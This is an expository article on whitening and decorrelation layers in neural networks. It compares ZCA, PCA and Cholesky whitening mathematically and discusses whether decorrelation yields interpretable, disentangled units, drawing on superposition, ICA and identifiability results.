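# Decorrelation and whitening layers as a way to get disentangled features in neural networks

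## What whitening is and why it might make units readable

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. For every input, each unit outputs a number, its activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. A whitening layer is an extra step that replaces a layer's activations with weighted combinations of them, chosen so that no two units are correlated and all units vary by the same amount. Engineers first added whitening to networks to speed up training. Some researchers hope it will also let a person look at a single unit and say what it responds to, because when two units carry much the same signal, nobody can say what either one contributes without also looking at the other.

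### Covariance, correlation and whitening

A unit's variance over many inputs is the average squared difference between its activation and its mean. The covariance of two units is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive if the units tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relationship. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the scale of the units. For a layer of d units, the covariance matrix Σ is a d × d table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere.

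Decorrelation makes the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix Σ zero, or pushes them towards zero. Whitening also sets every variance to 1, so that Σ becomes the identity matrix. The name comes from white noise, whose components are uncorrelated and equally strong. Whitening a layer means subtracting each unit's mean and multiplying the result by a whitening matrix W, which can be any matrix that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Infinitely many matrices do, because whitened activations stay white after any rotation. The usual choices, ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening, differ in the rotation they use.

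Suppose that two units have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Their activations, plotted against each other, form a cloud stretched along the diagonal. ZCA whitening, the version that changes the activations least, replaces the first unit with 1.49 times itself minus 0.75 times the second, and does the same for the second with the roles swapped. Each new unit is still mostly the same as the old one, minus part of the signal the two units shared.

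A softer method is to add a decorrelation penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty discourages correlation between units without enforcing whiteness.

### Batch normalisation

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) proposed batch normalisation, the closest method to whitening in common use, as a substitute that needs less computation. Researchers had long known that a network trains faster on whitened inputs, and Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the same advantage for every internal layer. Full whitening looked impractical to them because it requires the inverse square root of the covariance matrix and the derivatives of that operation, which take a lot of computation and do not exist everywhere. Networks are also trained on mini-batches, small samples of the data, and if a mini-batch has fewer examples than the layer has units, its covariance matrix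 has no inverse.

They therefore normalised each unit separately:

x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The mean and variance come from the mini-batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, so it can undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss. With this normalisation, an image classifier reached the same accuracy as before in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

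Shifting and rescaling units one at a time cannot remove a correlation between them. The two units in the example above still have a correlation of 0.8 after the normalising step. *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the extreme case where all the points lie close to the line y = x, and batch normalisation does not change the shape of the cloud. A batch-normalised network is therefore a natural control in whitening experiments, since it already centres and rescales the units and lacks only the decorrelation.

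### What a readable unit would be

Interpretability researchers usually use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a working definition of a feature as a property that would reliably get its own unit in a sufficiently large network. This definition avoids limiting features to concepts that people understand, because a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that no one yet recognises. The paper also treats each feature as a direction in activation space, so a layer's output is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A unit is one axis of that space, and a feature may or may not lie along it.

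A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also includes "unrelated" in its definition. A unit that responds to dogs seen from the front and from the side is therefore not polysemantic, because both views show the same concept.

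One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but this does little harm when the features are rare, because they seldom occur together. A layer that stores more features than it has units cannot give each feature its own unit, so some units must be polysemantic.

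A representation is disentangled if each unit responds to a single underlying factor of the data. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set this as a goal for the field. In their example, a photograph results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces. These factors interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They assumed that different factors tend to change independently of one another. If that is right, units that each respond to a different factor will be uncorrelated. Much of the disagreement about whitening arises because units can also be uncorrelated without each responding to a single factor.

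### Uncorrelated, independent and meaningful

Two units are uncorrelated if their covariance is zero. They are statistically independent if knowing one activation gives no information about the other. Formally, this means their joint probability distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Independent units with finite variances are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated units can still be dependent.

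Let x take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let y = x². For example, x could be the tilt of a line (left, none or right) and y whether the line is tilted at all. Both x and xy = x³ have mean 0, so the covariance of x and y is zero, even though x completely determines y. Whitening this pair changes only the means and scales and leaves the dependence intact, because covariance measures only linear relations.

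Units can be uncorrelated, or even independent, without being meaningful to a person. Suppose that two features, "cat" and "car", vary independently and equally strongly, and that one unit outputs cat + car while another outputs cat − car. The covariance of the two units is the variance of "cat" minus the variance of "car", which is zero. Whitening therefore has no correlation to remove, even though both units respond to both features. If the two features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the units are also independent. Elhage and colleagues use the same pair of concepts to explain why they would count cat and car as features and the sum and difference as mixtures.

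Meaningful units can also be correlated. A unit for snow and a unit for skis may each be easy to interpret and still activate together, since photographs of skis tend to contain snow. Whitening would subtract some of the snow unit's activation from the ski unit's, so the ski unit would then mix the two concepts.

### Redundancy reduction and the study of vision

The idea that a good code removes repetition came into this field from sensory physiology. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, suggested that relays in the sensory nerves recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. In information theory, redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Barlow compared the relay to a newspaper editor, who prints only what is news. A morning paper doesn't report that the sun set last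 night, because readers assume it did. Similarly, an efficient nerve code uses few impulses for expected inputs and more for unusual ones.

Barlow did not claim that the recoded signals would be simple. In his smallest example, two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two fibres leave it. Both inputs fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average leaves both outputs silent for the most common input, in which neither A nor B fires, and makes both outputs fire for the rarest, B without A. To lose no information, the code must then make one output fire exactly when only one of A and B fires. That output has a definite meaning, but describing it requires both A and B.

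Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, turned the idea into a theory of the eye, arguing that the retina makes its output as statistically independent as the need to suppress noise allows. Recordings support this theory only partly. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded from 152 output cells of the salamander retina and found that their firing was less correlated than the natural scenes shown, but still significantly correlated. Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, showed marmoset retinas videos that mimicked an animal's gaze movements. One cell type decorrelated the input strongly and another hardly at all. Noise does not explain the difference well, because the most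 correlated cells were also the most reliable.

Barlow later changed his mind about the purpose of the code. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he noted that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the first visual area of the cortex has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases between them. He also saw a drawback in compressed codes, which typically keep many neurons active at once and in general have no neuron that responds to one input of interest and nothing else. This nearly describes a layer of polysemantic units, and it suggests that removing redundancy may conflict with making single units readable.

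Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, ran the experiment closest to present-day whitening layers and gave ZCA its name. They cut 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four photographs of natural scenes and compared three sets of filters, all of which decorrelate the pixels. The PCA filters were wave patterns that spanned the whole patch. Each ZCA filter compared a single pixel with its immediate surroundings. The third set came from independent component analysis (ICA), which seeks outputs that are independent as well as uncorrelated. Only the ICA filters looked like edge detectors, similar to those of cells in the visual cortex. Their outputs were also much sparser, meaning near zero most of the time and occasionally large. Kurtosis, a measure of sparseness that is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, averaged 10.04 for ICA, 4.5 for ZCA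 and 3.74 for PCA. The patches were whitened with ZCA before ICA was applied, and the edge filters appeared once the independence criterion had selected among the many possible decorrelated codes.

The main alternative to decorrelation is an L1 activation penalty, which encourages sparseness directly by adding to the training loss a term proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations. The penalty favours codes in which few units are active at a time. This matches one of the general priors listed by Bengio and colleagues, that only a small fraction of the possible factors matters for any one observation.

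### The case for whitening hidden units

The argument from duplicated signals is strongest when someone interprets the weights. If two units always have the same activation, a later layer computes the same thing whether it gives them weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2, so one can learn little about either unit from its weight. Strong but imperfect correlation leaves a milder form of this ambiguity.

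Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving clinical interpretability of linear neuroimaging models through feature whitening*, trained linear classifiers on 280 regional brain volumes to distinguish patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder from healthy people. Before whitening, the four largest weights in the schizophrenia model belonged to the left and right halves of two regions. The team then applied a variant of ZCA to known pairs, such as the left and right halves of a region. Afterwards, the left-hand duplicates dropped out of the top seven and other regions, including the hippocampus, entered. Accuracy did not change significantly. The new rankings agreed better with published meta-analyses for bipolar disorder, but for schizophrenia the overall agreement was still not statistically significant.

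Correlation can also make an irrelevant input look important. A background pixel that contains no information about an object may still help a model cancel noise in a pixel that does, and methods that score each pixel's importance will then highlight the background. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using small synthetic images in which they knew the relevant pixels. Correlated backgrounds made the importance scores less accurate. On average, ZCA and two close relatives restored accuracy almost to its level with uncorrelated backgrounds, while Cholesky whitening helped less. The gains varied a good deal across the 16 scoring methods and the types of model.

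Both studies whitened inputs that already had names, such as a brain region or a pixel, and the form of ZCA they used kept each input close to its original. Hidden units have no such names, so the case for whitening them needs a further argument. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) give a geometric one in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. If a layer's activations form a long, thin cloud, examples of two unrelated concepts can lie in nearly the same direction from the centre, which makes the concepts look alike. Whitening makes the cloud round and gives the concepts room to lie at right angles. *SaliencyDecor* (2026) goes further and identifies correlation between features as a key cause of poor saliency maps, the images that show which pixels influenced a decision. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) applies whitening to the analysis of trained models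 with a similar aim. However, a round cloud has no preferred axes, so Chen and colleagues also added a rotation, learned from labelled examples, to align each concept with its own axis.

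## ZCA, PCA and Cholesky whitening compared mathematically

The standard whitening methods set the rotation by a fixed rule instead of learning it from labelled examples. The rule determines how closely each output resembles the unit it replaces.

### The whitening condition

Let x be the vector of a layer's d activations, with the means already subtracted, and let z = Wx be the new activations. The covariance matrix of z is WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Whitening therefore requires

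WΣWᵀ = I,

where I is the identity matrix. If Σ has an inverse, W must have one too. Multiplying by W⁻¹ on the left and (Wᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives Σ = W⁻¹(Wᵀ)⁻¹ = (WᵀW)⁻¹, and inverting both sides gives the condition WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and satisfies QQᵀ = I. If W whitens the activations, so does QW. Lee, Jelenkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Adaptive Eigenspectrum Remapping in Transcranial Ultrasound Localization Microscopy*, use whitening to suppress unwanted echoes in ultrasound images of blood flow, and give the proof in one line:

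(QW)Σ(QW)ᵀ = Q(WΣWᵀ)Qᵀ = QQᵀ = I.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) give the main comparison of whitening methods in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*. They write every whitening matrix as W = QΣ^(-1/2), where Q is orthogonal and Σ^(-1/2) is the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is Σ⁻¹. Choosing a whitening method therefore means choosing Q. Apart from reflections, there is one angle to choose for two units and d(d − 1)/2 for d units, which is 294,528 for a layer of 768 units.

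### The formulas

PCA and ZCA whitening both start from the decomposition Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal axes, perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. The diagonal matrix Λ holds the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along these axes, from largest to smallest. ZCA-cor, a variant of ZCA, also uses the correlation matrix P and the diagonal matrix V of the individual units' variances.

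- PCA whitening: W = Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ. It rotates the activations onto the principal axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.
- ZCA whitening: W = UΛ^(-1/2)Uᵀ = Σ^(-1/2). It does the same and then rotates back, so Q = I.
- ZCA-cor whitening: W = P^(-1/2)V^(-1/2). It first gives every unit variance 1 and then applies ZCA.
- Cholesky whitening: W = L⁻¹, where L is the matrix with zeros above the diagonal and positive numbers on it for which LLᵀ = Σ.

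Cholesky whitening is the same as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, as Nouraie and Muller (2026) explain in *Decorrelation Before Variable Selection*. Each output is the part of a unit that the earlier units do not predict, rescaled to have a variance of 1.

In the earlier example of two units with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. One principal axis runs along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, with variance 1.8, and the other is perpendicular to it, with variance 0.2. For Cholesky whitening, the best linear prediction of x₂ from x₁ is 0.8x₁. The remainder x₂ − 0.8x₁ has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so the second output is that remainder divided by 0.6. ZCA-cor gives the same result as ZCA here because both variances are 1.

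| Method | First output | Second output | Correlation with own input | Correlation with the other input | Total squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.491x₁ − 0.745x₂ | −0.745x₁ + 1.491x₂ | 0.894, 0.894 | 0.447, 0.447 | 0.42 |
| PCA | 0.527x₁ + 0.527x₂ | −1.581x₁ + 1.581x₂ | 0.949, 0.316 | 0.949, −0.316 | 1.47 |
| Cholesky | x₁ | −1.333x₁ + 1.667x₂ | 1, 0.6 | 0.8, 0 | 0.80 |

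If each unit is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.8 corresponds to 36.9°. Whitening produces arrows at right angles. ZCA turns both arrows outwards by 26.6°, so each output has a correlation of 0.894 with its original unit. *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) describes the same geometry for the basis vectors of quantum mechanics, where physicists call the operation Löwdin orthogonalisation. Cholesky whitening leaves the first arrow in place and turns the second by 53.1°, so the second output has a correlation of 0.6 with its original unit. PCA puts its first new arrow midway between the two old ones, so the first output is equally correlated with both units.

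### What each method optimises

Kessy and colleagues compare the methods through the cross-covariance matrix Φ, which holds the covariance of every output with every input. It equals WΣ, or QΣ^(1/2). The expected squared distance between the whitened and original activations is

E|z − x|² = d − 2 tr(Φ) + (the sum of the original variances),

where the trace tr(Φ) is the sum of the diagonal entries, the covariances of the outputs with their own inputs. Only this term depends on W, so the smallest distance goes with the largest trace.

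To find the largest trace, Kessy and colleagues rewrite it as a sum over the principal axes, √λ₁B₁₁ + √λ₂B₂₂ + …, where the λs are the eigenvalues and B = UᵀQU. B is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the sum is largest when every Bᵢᵢ is 1. This happens only if Q = I, which is ZCA. Eldar and Oppenheim (2002), in *MMSE Whitening and Subspace Whitening*, had earlier derived the whitening transformation whose output is closest to its input in mean squared error. In the two-unit example, the trace is 1.789 times the cosine of the angle by which Q rotates. The angle is 0° for ZCA, 26.6° for Cholesky and 45° for PCA, which reproduces the distances in the table.

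The theorem concerns the sum over all units, so it doesn't guarantee that ZCA is the best choice for each individual unit. In the example, Cholesky whitening keeps the first unit intact, but ZCA does not.

The sum of covariances that ZCA maximises also depends on the scale of the units. Suppose the second unit's activations become ten times larger while the correlation stays at 0.8. The squared distance between inputs and outputs then gives most weight to the second unit. ZCA now produces outputs that correlate 0.659 and 0.997 with their own inputs. The second output correlates 0.753 with the first unit, more than the first output does, so output 1 no longer reliably stands for unit 1. ZCA-cor avoids this by maximising the sum of the correlations instead, which gives 0.894 for both outputs whatever the scale. Switching from ZCA to ZCA-cor is a small change in a network. *On Batch Orthogonalization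 Layers* (Blanchette and Laganière, 2018) implements ZCA-cor as batch normalisation, without its learned scale and shift, followed by ZCA.

PCA whitening aims for compression instead. Kessy and colleagues measure this by adding up each output's squared covariances with all the inputs. PCA makes this total as large as possible for the first output, then for the second, and so on, and the totals equal the eigenvalues. In the example they are 1.8 and 0.2, compared with 1 and 1 for ZCA. Because PCA sorts its outputs by eigenvalue, two outputs can swap positions when the eigenvalues change, which makes PCA a poor choice during training.

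Cholesky whitening is the only whitening, apart from sign changes, in which each output is uncorrelated with every input that comes before it in the order. It optimises neither quantity.

With any of these methods, the squared correlations of an input with all the outputs add up to 1. In the example, 0.894² + 0.447² = 1 for either input under ZCA, and 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 for the second input under Cholesky. The outputs together determine every input exactly, so the methods differ only in how they distribute the information about each input across the outputs.

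Kessy and colleagues also compared the methods on a classic data set of four measurements from each of 150 iris flowers. The correlation between each output and its own input ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 with ZCA-cor and from 0.57 to 0.90 with ZCA. For the last two PCA outputs, it was only 0.01 and 0.15. Cholesky whitening left one measurement unchanged, but another output had a correlation of only 0.27 with its input. Kessy and colleagues recommend ZCA-cor when the variables should keep their original interpretation. This is less useful for hidden units, because an output that stays close to a polysemantic unit will probably be polysemantic as well.

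### Order dependence

If Cholesky whitening processes the second unit first, it leaves that unit unchanged and turns the first into 1.667x₁ − 1.333x₂. The correlations of the first and second outputs with their own inputs then change from 1 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 1. Under ZCA, reversing the order of the units only reverses the order of the outputs.

*Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses the point x = (2, 0) and a correlation of 0.9 to show how much the order of the variables can matter for a single input. With the correlation of 0.8 used here, Cholesky whitening in the usual order gives outputs of 2 and −2.67, which makes the second unit look unusually low. The reverse order gives 3.33 for the first unit and 0 for the second, which makes the first unit look unusually high and the second look normal. ZCA gives 2.98 and −1.49 in either order. The sum of the squared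 outputs, which measures how unusual the input is overall, is 11.1 in all three cases because |z|² = xᵀWᵀWx = xᵀΣ⁻¹x for every whitening matrix W.

The general reason is that the symmetric inverse square root commutes with reordering. If P now stands for a matrix that permutes the units, then

(PΣPᵀ)^(-1/2) = PΣ^(-1/2)Pᵀ.

The right-hand side is the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is the inverse of PΣPᵀ. Reordering a triangular matrix in the same way generally puts non-zero entries above the diagonal, so the result is no longer a Cholesky matrix.

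Authors also start from different ends of the unit order. Kessy and colleagues factorise Σ⁻¹ instead of Σ, which leaves the last unit unchanged instead of the first. Nouraie and Muller point out that this amounts to reversing the order of the units. "Cholesky whitening" of the same data can therefore give different outputs in different papers.

Pixels and hidden units usually have no natural order, unlike measurements over time. In their tests of importance scores, Clark and colleagues left the top-left pixel of each image unchanged and then worked along the rows, one of 64! possible orders for an 8 × 8 image. They suggest this arbitrary choice as a reason Cholesky whitening helped less than ZCA.

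When the units are well ordered, Cholesky whitening has a benefit that ZCA cannot match. Suppose a later layer uses only the first of the two units, with weights of 1 and 0. After Cholesky whitening, those weights still compute the same quantity. After ZCA, the layer needs weights of 0.894 and 0.447, so the quantity depends on both whitened units. Nouraie and Muller studied this problem in regression, where statisticians want to know which variables affect an outcome. They proved that Cholesky is, up to signs, the only whitening that always gives irrelevant variables a weight of zero when the relevant ones come first.

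Cholesky whitening can give an irrelevant variable a nonzero weight if that variable comes before a relevant one in the order. In one counterexample, an outcome depends equally on the first and third variables and not on the second. The second and third variables are uncorrelated, yet the weights after whitening are 1.5, −0.375 and 0.781. This happens because removing the first variable's contribution from the second leaves a remainder that does correlate with the third, so the remainder picks up part of the third variable's effect. Ordering a layer's units well would therefore require already knowing which of them matter.

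### The small constant ε

Whitening divides by the square root of the variance along each principal axis, so an axis with almost no variance gets a very large multiplier. Suppose the correlation in the example rises to 0.9998, as it might for two near-duplicate units. The variance along the second axis, which measures their difference, falls to 0.0002. ZCA multiplies the component along that axis by 71, and the first output becomes 35.7x₁ − 35.0x₂. If the tiny difference between the units is noise, noise makes up half the variance of each output. Each output also correlates less with its own input as the units become more alike. Here that correlation is 0.714, compared with 0.700 for the other input.

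Cholesky whitening has the same difficulty. Nouraie and Muller warn that when earlier variables completely predict a later one, the remainder of that variable is only rounding error, which the method then scales up to unit variance.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to every diagonal entry of Σ before computing W, as both Huang and colleagues and Blanchette and Laganière do in their whitening layers. This adds ε to each eigenvalue and leaves the principal axes where they were, so the ZCA matrix becomes

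W = U(Λ + εI)^(-1/2)Uᵀ.

No multiplier can now exceed 1/√ε. The output variance along an axis with original variance λ is λ/(λ + ε), which is close to 1 if λ is much larger than ε and close to 0 if it is much smaller. With ε = 0.01, the difference between the near-duplicates has an output variance of 0.02 instead of 1, while the signal they share has an output variance of 0.995. If λ is zero, the output variance is also zero, because rescaling a constant can't make it vary.

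Adding ε means the outputs are no longer exactly white. In the original example, with a correlation of 0.8, setting ε = 0.1 leaves a correlation of 0.17 between the outputs, and ε = 1 leaves 0.59. As ε grows further, the correlation approaches 0.8 and the layer gets closer to just shrinking all its inputs by the same factor. The same ε also has less effect on a layer with large activations than on one with small activations. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) deals with this by multiplying ε by the average variance of the units.

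There are other ways to handle small variances. Blanchette and Laganière also tried setting a minimum eigenvalue, equal to a fraction of the largest one. Eldar and Oppenheim whiten only the subspace in which the data vary. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing by the variance raised to a power below one half, which would reduce the differences in variance between axes without removing them.

The constant ε can greatly affect how well whitened vectors work for search. In *Isotropy Matters*, Diera, Galke and Scherp (2024) applied ZCA to the vectors that language models produce for code and for the comments describing it. They scored searches by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct result. For Go code, CodeBERT scored 0.002 both without whitening and with full ZCA, but 0.252 with the best ε value they tried.

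## Theory: what decorrelation can and cannot separate

Some rotations of a whitened layer give units that each respond to one feature, and others give units that respond to several. The covariance matrix is the identity in both cases, so choosing between them requires information beyond the covariance.

### What whitening removes and what it leaves

The earlier units cat + car and cat − car were uncorrelated but mixed. Suppose that half of all images contain a cat and half contain a car, independently, and code each as +1 if present and −1 if absent. The units (cat − car)/√2 and (cat + car)/√2 then have variance 1 and are the two sources rotated by 45 degrees. The layer is already white, so ZCA and Cholesky whitening leave it unchanged. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA whitening has no unique principal axes and its result depends on which axes the software returns. The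 sum unit outputs 1.41 for images with both objects, −1.41 for images with neither and 0 for the rest.

Whitening does undo other kinds of mixing. Let the activations be x = As, where s holds independent sources with variance 1 and A is an unknown invertible mixing matrix. The whitened activations are z = WAs, and their covariance matrix is the identity, so

(WA)(WA)ᵀ = I.

Whitening therefore removes the stretching and shearing, leaving an orthogonal mixing matrix, which is a rotation or reflection. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) describes this as solving half of the problem, because an orthogonal matrix has about half as many unknowns as a general one.

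The remaining rotation is sometimes zero, but that depends on how the mixing arose. Take the two units with a correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example. Each source might leak equally into the other's unit:

x₁ = 0.894s₁ + 0.447s₂, x₂ = 0.447s₁ + 0.894s₂.

ZCA then recovers both sources exactly. Alternatively, the leak might run in one direction only:

x₁ = s₁, x₂ = 0.8s₁ + 0.6s₂.

Here Cholesky whitening recovers the sources, while the first ZCA output is 0.894s₁ − 0.447s₂. Both mixing models produce the same covariance matrix, so no calculation based only on that matrix can determine which model is correct. In general, ignoring the order and signs of the sources, ZCA separates them only if A is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and Cholesky whitening does so only if A is triangular. There is no known general reason to expect either condition to hold in a hidden layer.

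*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) describes the same freedom in terms of the next layer. If that layer computes Bh from the activations h, replacing h by Dh and B by BD⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix D. Cain did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. Each vector's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average overlap of 0.72 between the old and new lists (1 would mean identical lists). Whitening fixes the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them, leaving only the rotation undetermined.

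### Independent component analysis

ICA finds the missing rotation by using information about the data's distribution beyond its covariances. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. The aim is to recover each voice from the recordings alone.

By the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of sources usually looks more Gaussian than the sources themselves. After whitening, an ICA algorithm can therefore turn the axes until the outputs look as non-Gaussian as possible. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 is E(y⁴) − 3. If two independent sources have the same kurtosis κ, a unit that lies at an angle θ from one of them has kurtosis

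κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The kurtosis of a rotated unit is κ at 0 and 90 degrees and κ/2 at 45 degrees. In the cat and car example, each source has a kurtosis of −2 and each rotated unit has −1. An algorithm that maximises the absolute value of the kurtosis would rotate the axes by 45 degrees and recover one unit for cats and one for cars, but it could not determine which was which or whether +1 meant present or absent.

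Because a few extreme values can distort kurtosis, practical algorithms often use other measures of non-Gaussianity. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, recommends one that is essentially a smoothed negative absolute value, so it closely resembles an L1 penalty on whitened activations.

Gaussian sources defeat all of these measures. The joint density of two independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 is

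p(x₁, x₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the centre. Every rotation gives the same density, so the data contain no trace of the original axes. For such data, as Hyvärinen notes, whitening uses up all the information about dependence that there is. ICA can tolerate one Gaussian source, but if there are two or more, the rotation among them stays open.

The identifiability theorem for ICA also requires independent sources and a square, invertible mixing matrix. Hyvärinen reports that in practice ICA often works well even on components that are far from independent, which is moderately encouraging for hidden layers. Features that are rarely active are far from Gaussian, so the activations may well contain the information needed to find the rotation, but whitening alone does not use it.

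### Nonlinear mixtures

Photographs are nonlinear mixtures of the factors that produce them, and for nonlinear mixtures even independence is not enough to identify the factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any set of two or more independent, continuously distributed factors, there are infinitely many other sets with the same joint distribution in which every new factor depends on every original one.

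The proof uses the symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. It starts with independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, and replaces each value with its cumulative probability (the share of values below it), which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It then converts each uniform variable to a standard Gaussian and multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries. This mixes all the factors but leaves them independent and Gaussian. Reversing the first two conversions gives new factors with the same distribution as size and brightness, but a change in size now changes all of them.

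If one process generates images from size and brightness, another therefore generates the same images, with the same frequencies, from the scrambled factors. A representation that is disentangled for one process is entangled for the other, and a learning method that uses only the images cannot distinguish the two processes. ICA can still succeed because it considers only linear mixtures. If the factors are not Gaussian, the scrambling is generally nonlinear, so a linear model excludes it.

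The theorem is about arbitrary data and arbitrary models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that it does not account for any structure in real generative processes, and that some models may naturally converge on the true factors instead of the scrambled ones. Locatello and colleagues looked for such a tendency by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of simple images. These networks compress an image into a few numbers, ten in this study, and rebuild the image from them.

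One of the six methods in the study, DIP-VAE-I, adds a decorrelation penalty on those ten numbers. As intended, the dependence between the numbers, measured from their covariances, stayed low. Yet its disentanglement scores overlapped heavily with those of the other five methods, and no method was consistently best. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed used to start training. The team also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. This evidence is more telling for whitening than the theorem is, because it shows that removing correlation gave no dependable advantage even on simple data with independent factors.

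Having several views of the same scene, such as images from several cameras, helps identify the subspace that the shared factors occupy, but not the individual axes within it. Han, Matthes and Shen (2026), in *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA*, studied canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which learns a whitened representation of each view so that the representations correlate as strongly as possible. In their model, each view is an unknown nonlinear function of a linear mixture of shared factors and private noise. They proved that CCA can undo the nonlinear distortion and recover the shared subspace, provided that the factors and noise are Gaussian and the correlations are distinct enough. Whitening removes differences of scale and non-orthogonal linear mixing within each view, but a rotation remains undetermined because the CCA objective has the same value for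 every rotation of the outputs.

### Three features in two units

So far there have been as many units as sources. Under superposition there are more features than units, and then no rotation can help. Consider three independent features a, b and c, each with variance 1, which a layer of two units stores as directions 120 degrees apart:

u₁ = a − ½b − ½c, u₂ = 0.866b − 0.866c.

The variance of u₁ is 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5, the variance of u₂ is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and their covariance is −0.433 + 0.433 = 0. The covariance matrix is therefore 1.5 times the identity, so ZCA and Cholesky whitening only divide both units by 1.22. The first unit still responds to all three features and the second to two of them. Rotating the axes can align one feature with an axis, but it cannot give all three features their own axes because there are only two.

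Mathematicians call such an arrangement a tight frame, and *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (2011) gives these three directions as a well-known example, the Mercedes-Benz frame. Elhage and colleagues list triangles among the shapes that their toy networks formed, and *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) explains why tight frames are common in such networks. The explanation uses the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself, which is ⅔ in the triangle. In 3,200 training runs, with 1,024 features stored in 16 to 512 units, these shares added up to approximately the number of units. If the total equals the number of units exactly, the features must fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group must form a tight frame within its own subspace.

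When the features are independent and equally variable, as they were in those runs, every feature direction in such a network is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. ZCA whitening therefore rescales each direction without rotating it, so overlapping features stay at the same angle to each other. A different whitening matrix would only rotate the whole arrangement.

When features have unequal variances, whitening changes the angles between them, but not necessarily toward right angles. If a has variance 4 in the example above and b and c keep variance 1, whitening reduces the angle between a and each of the other two from 120 to 108 degrees. But it increases the angle between b and c from 120 to 143 degrees, so they interfere more.

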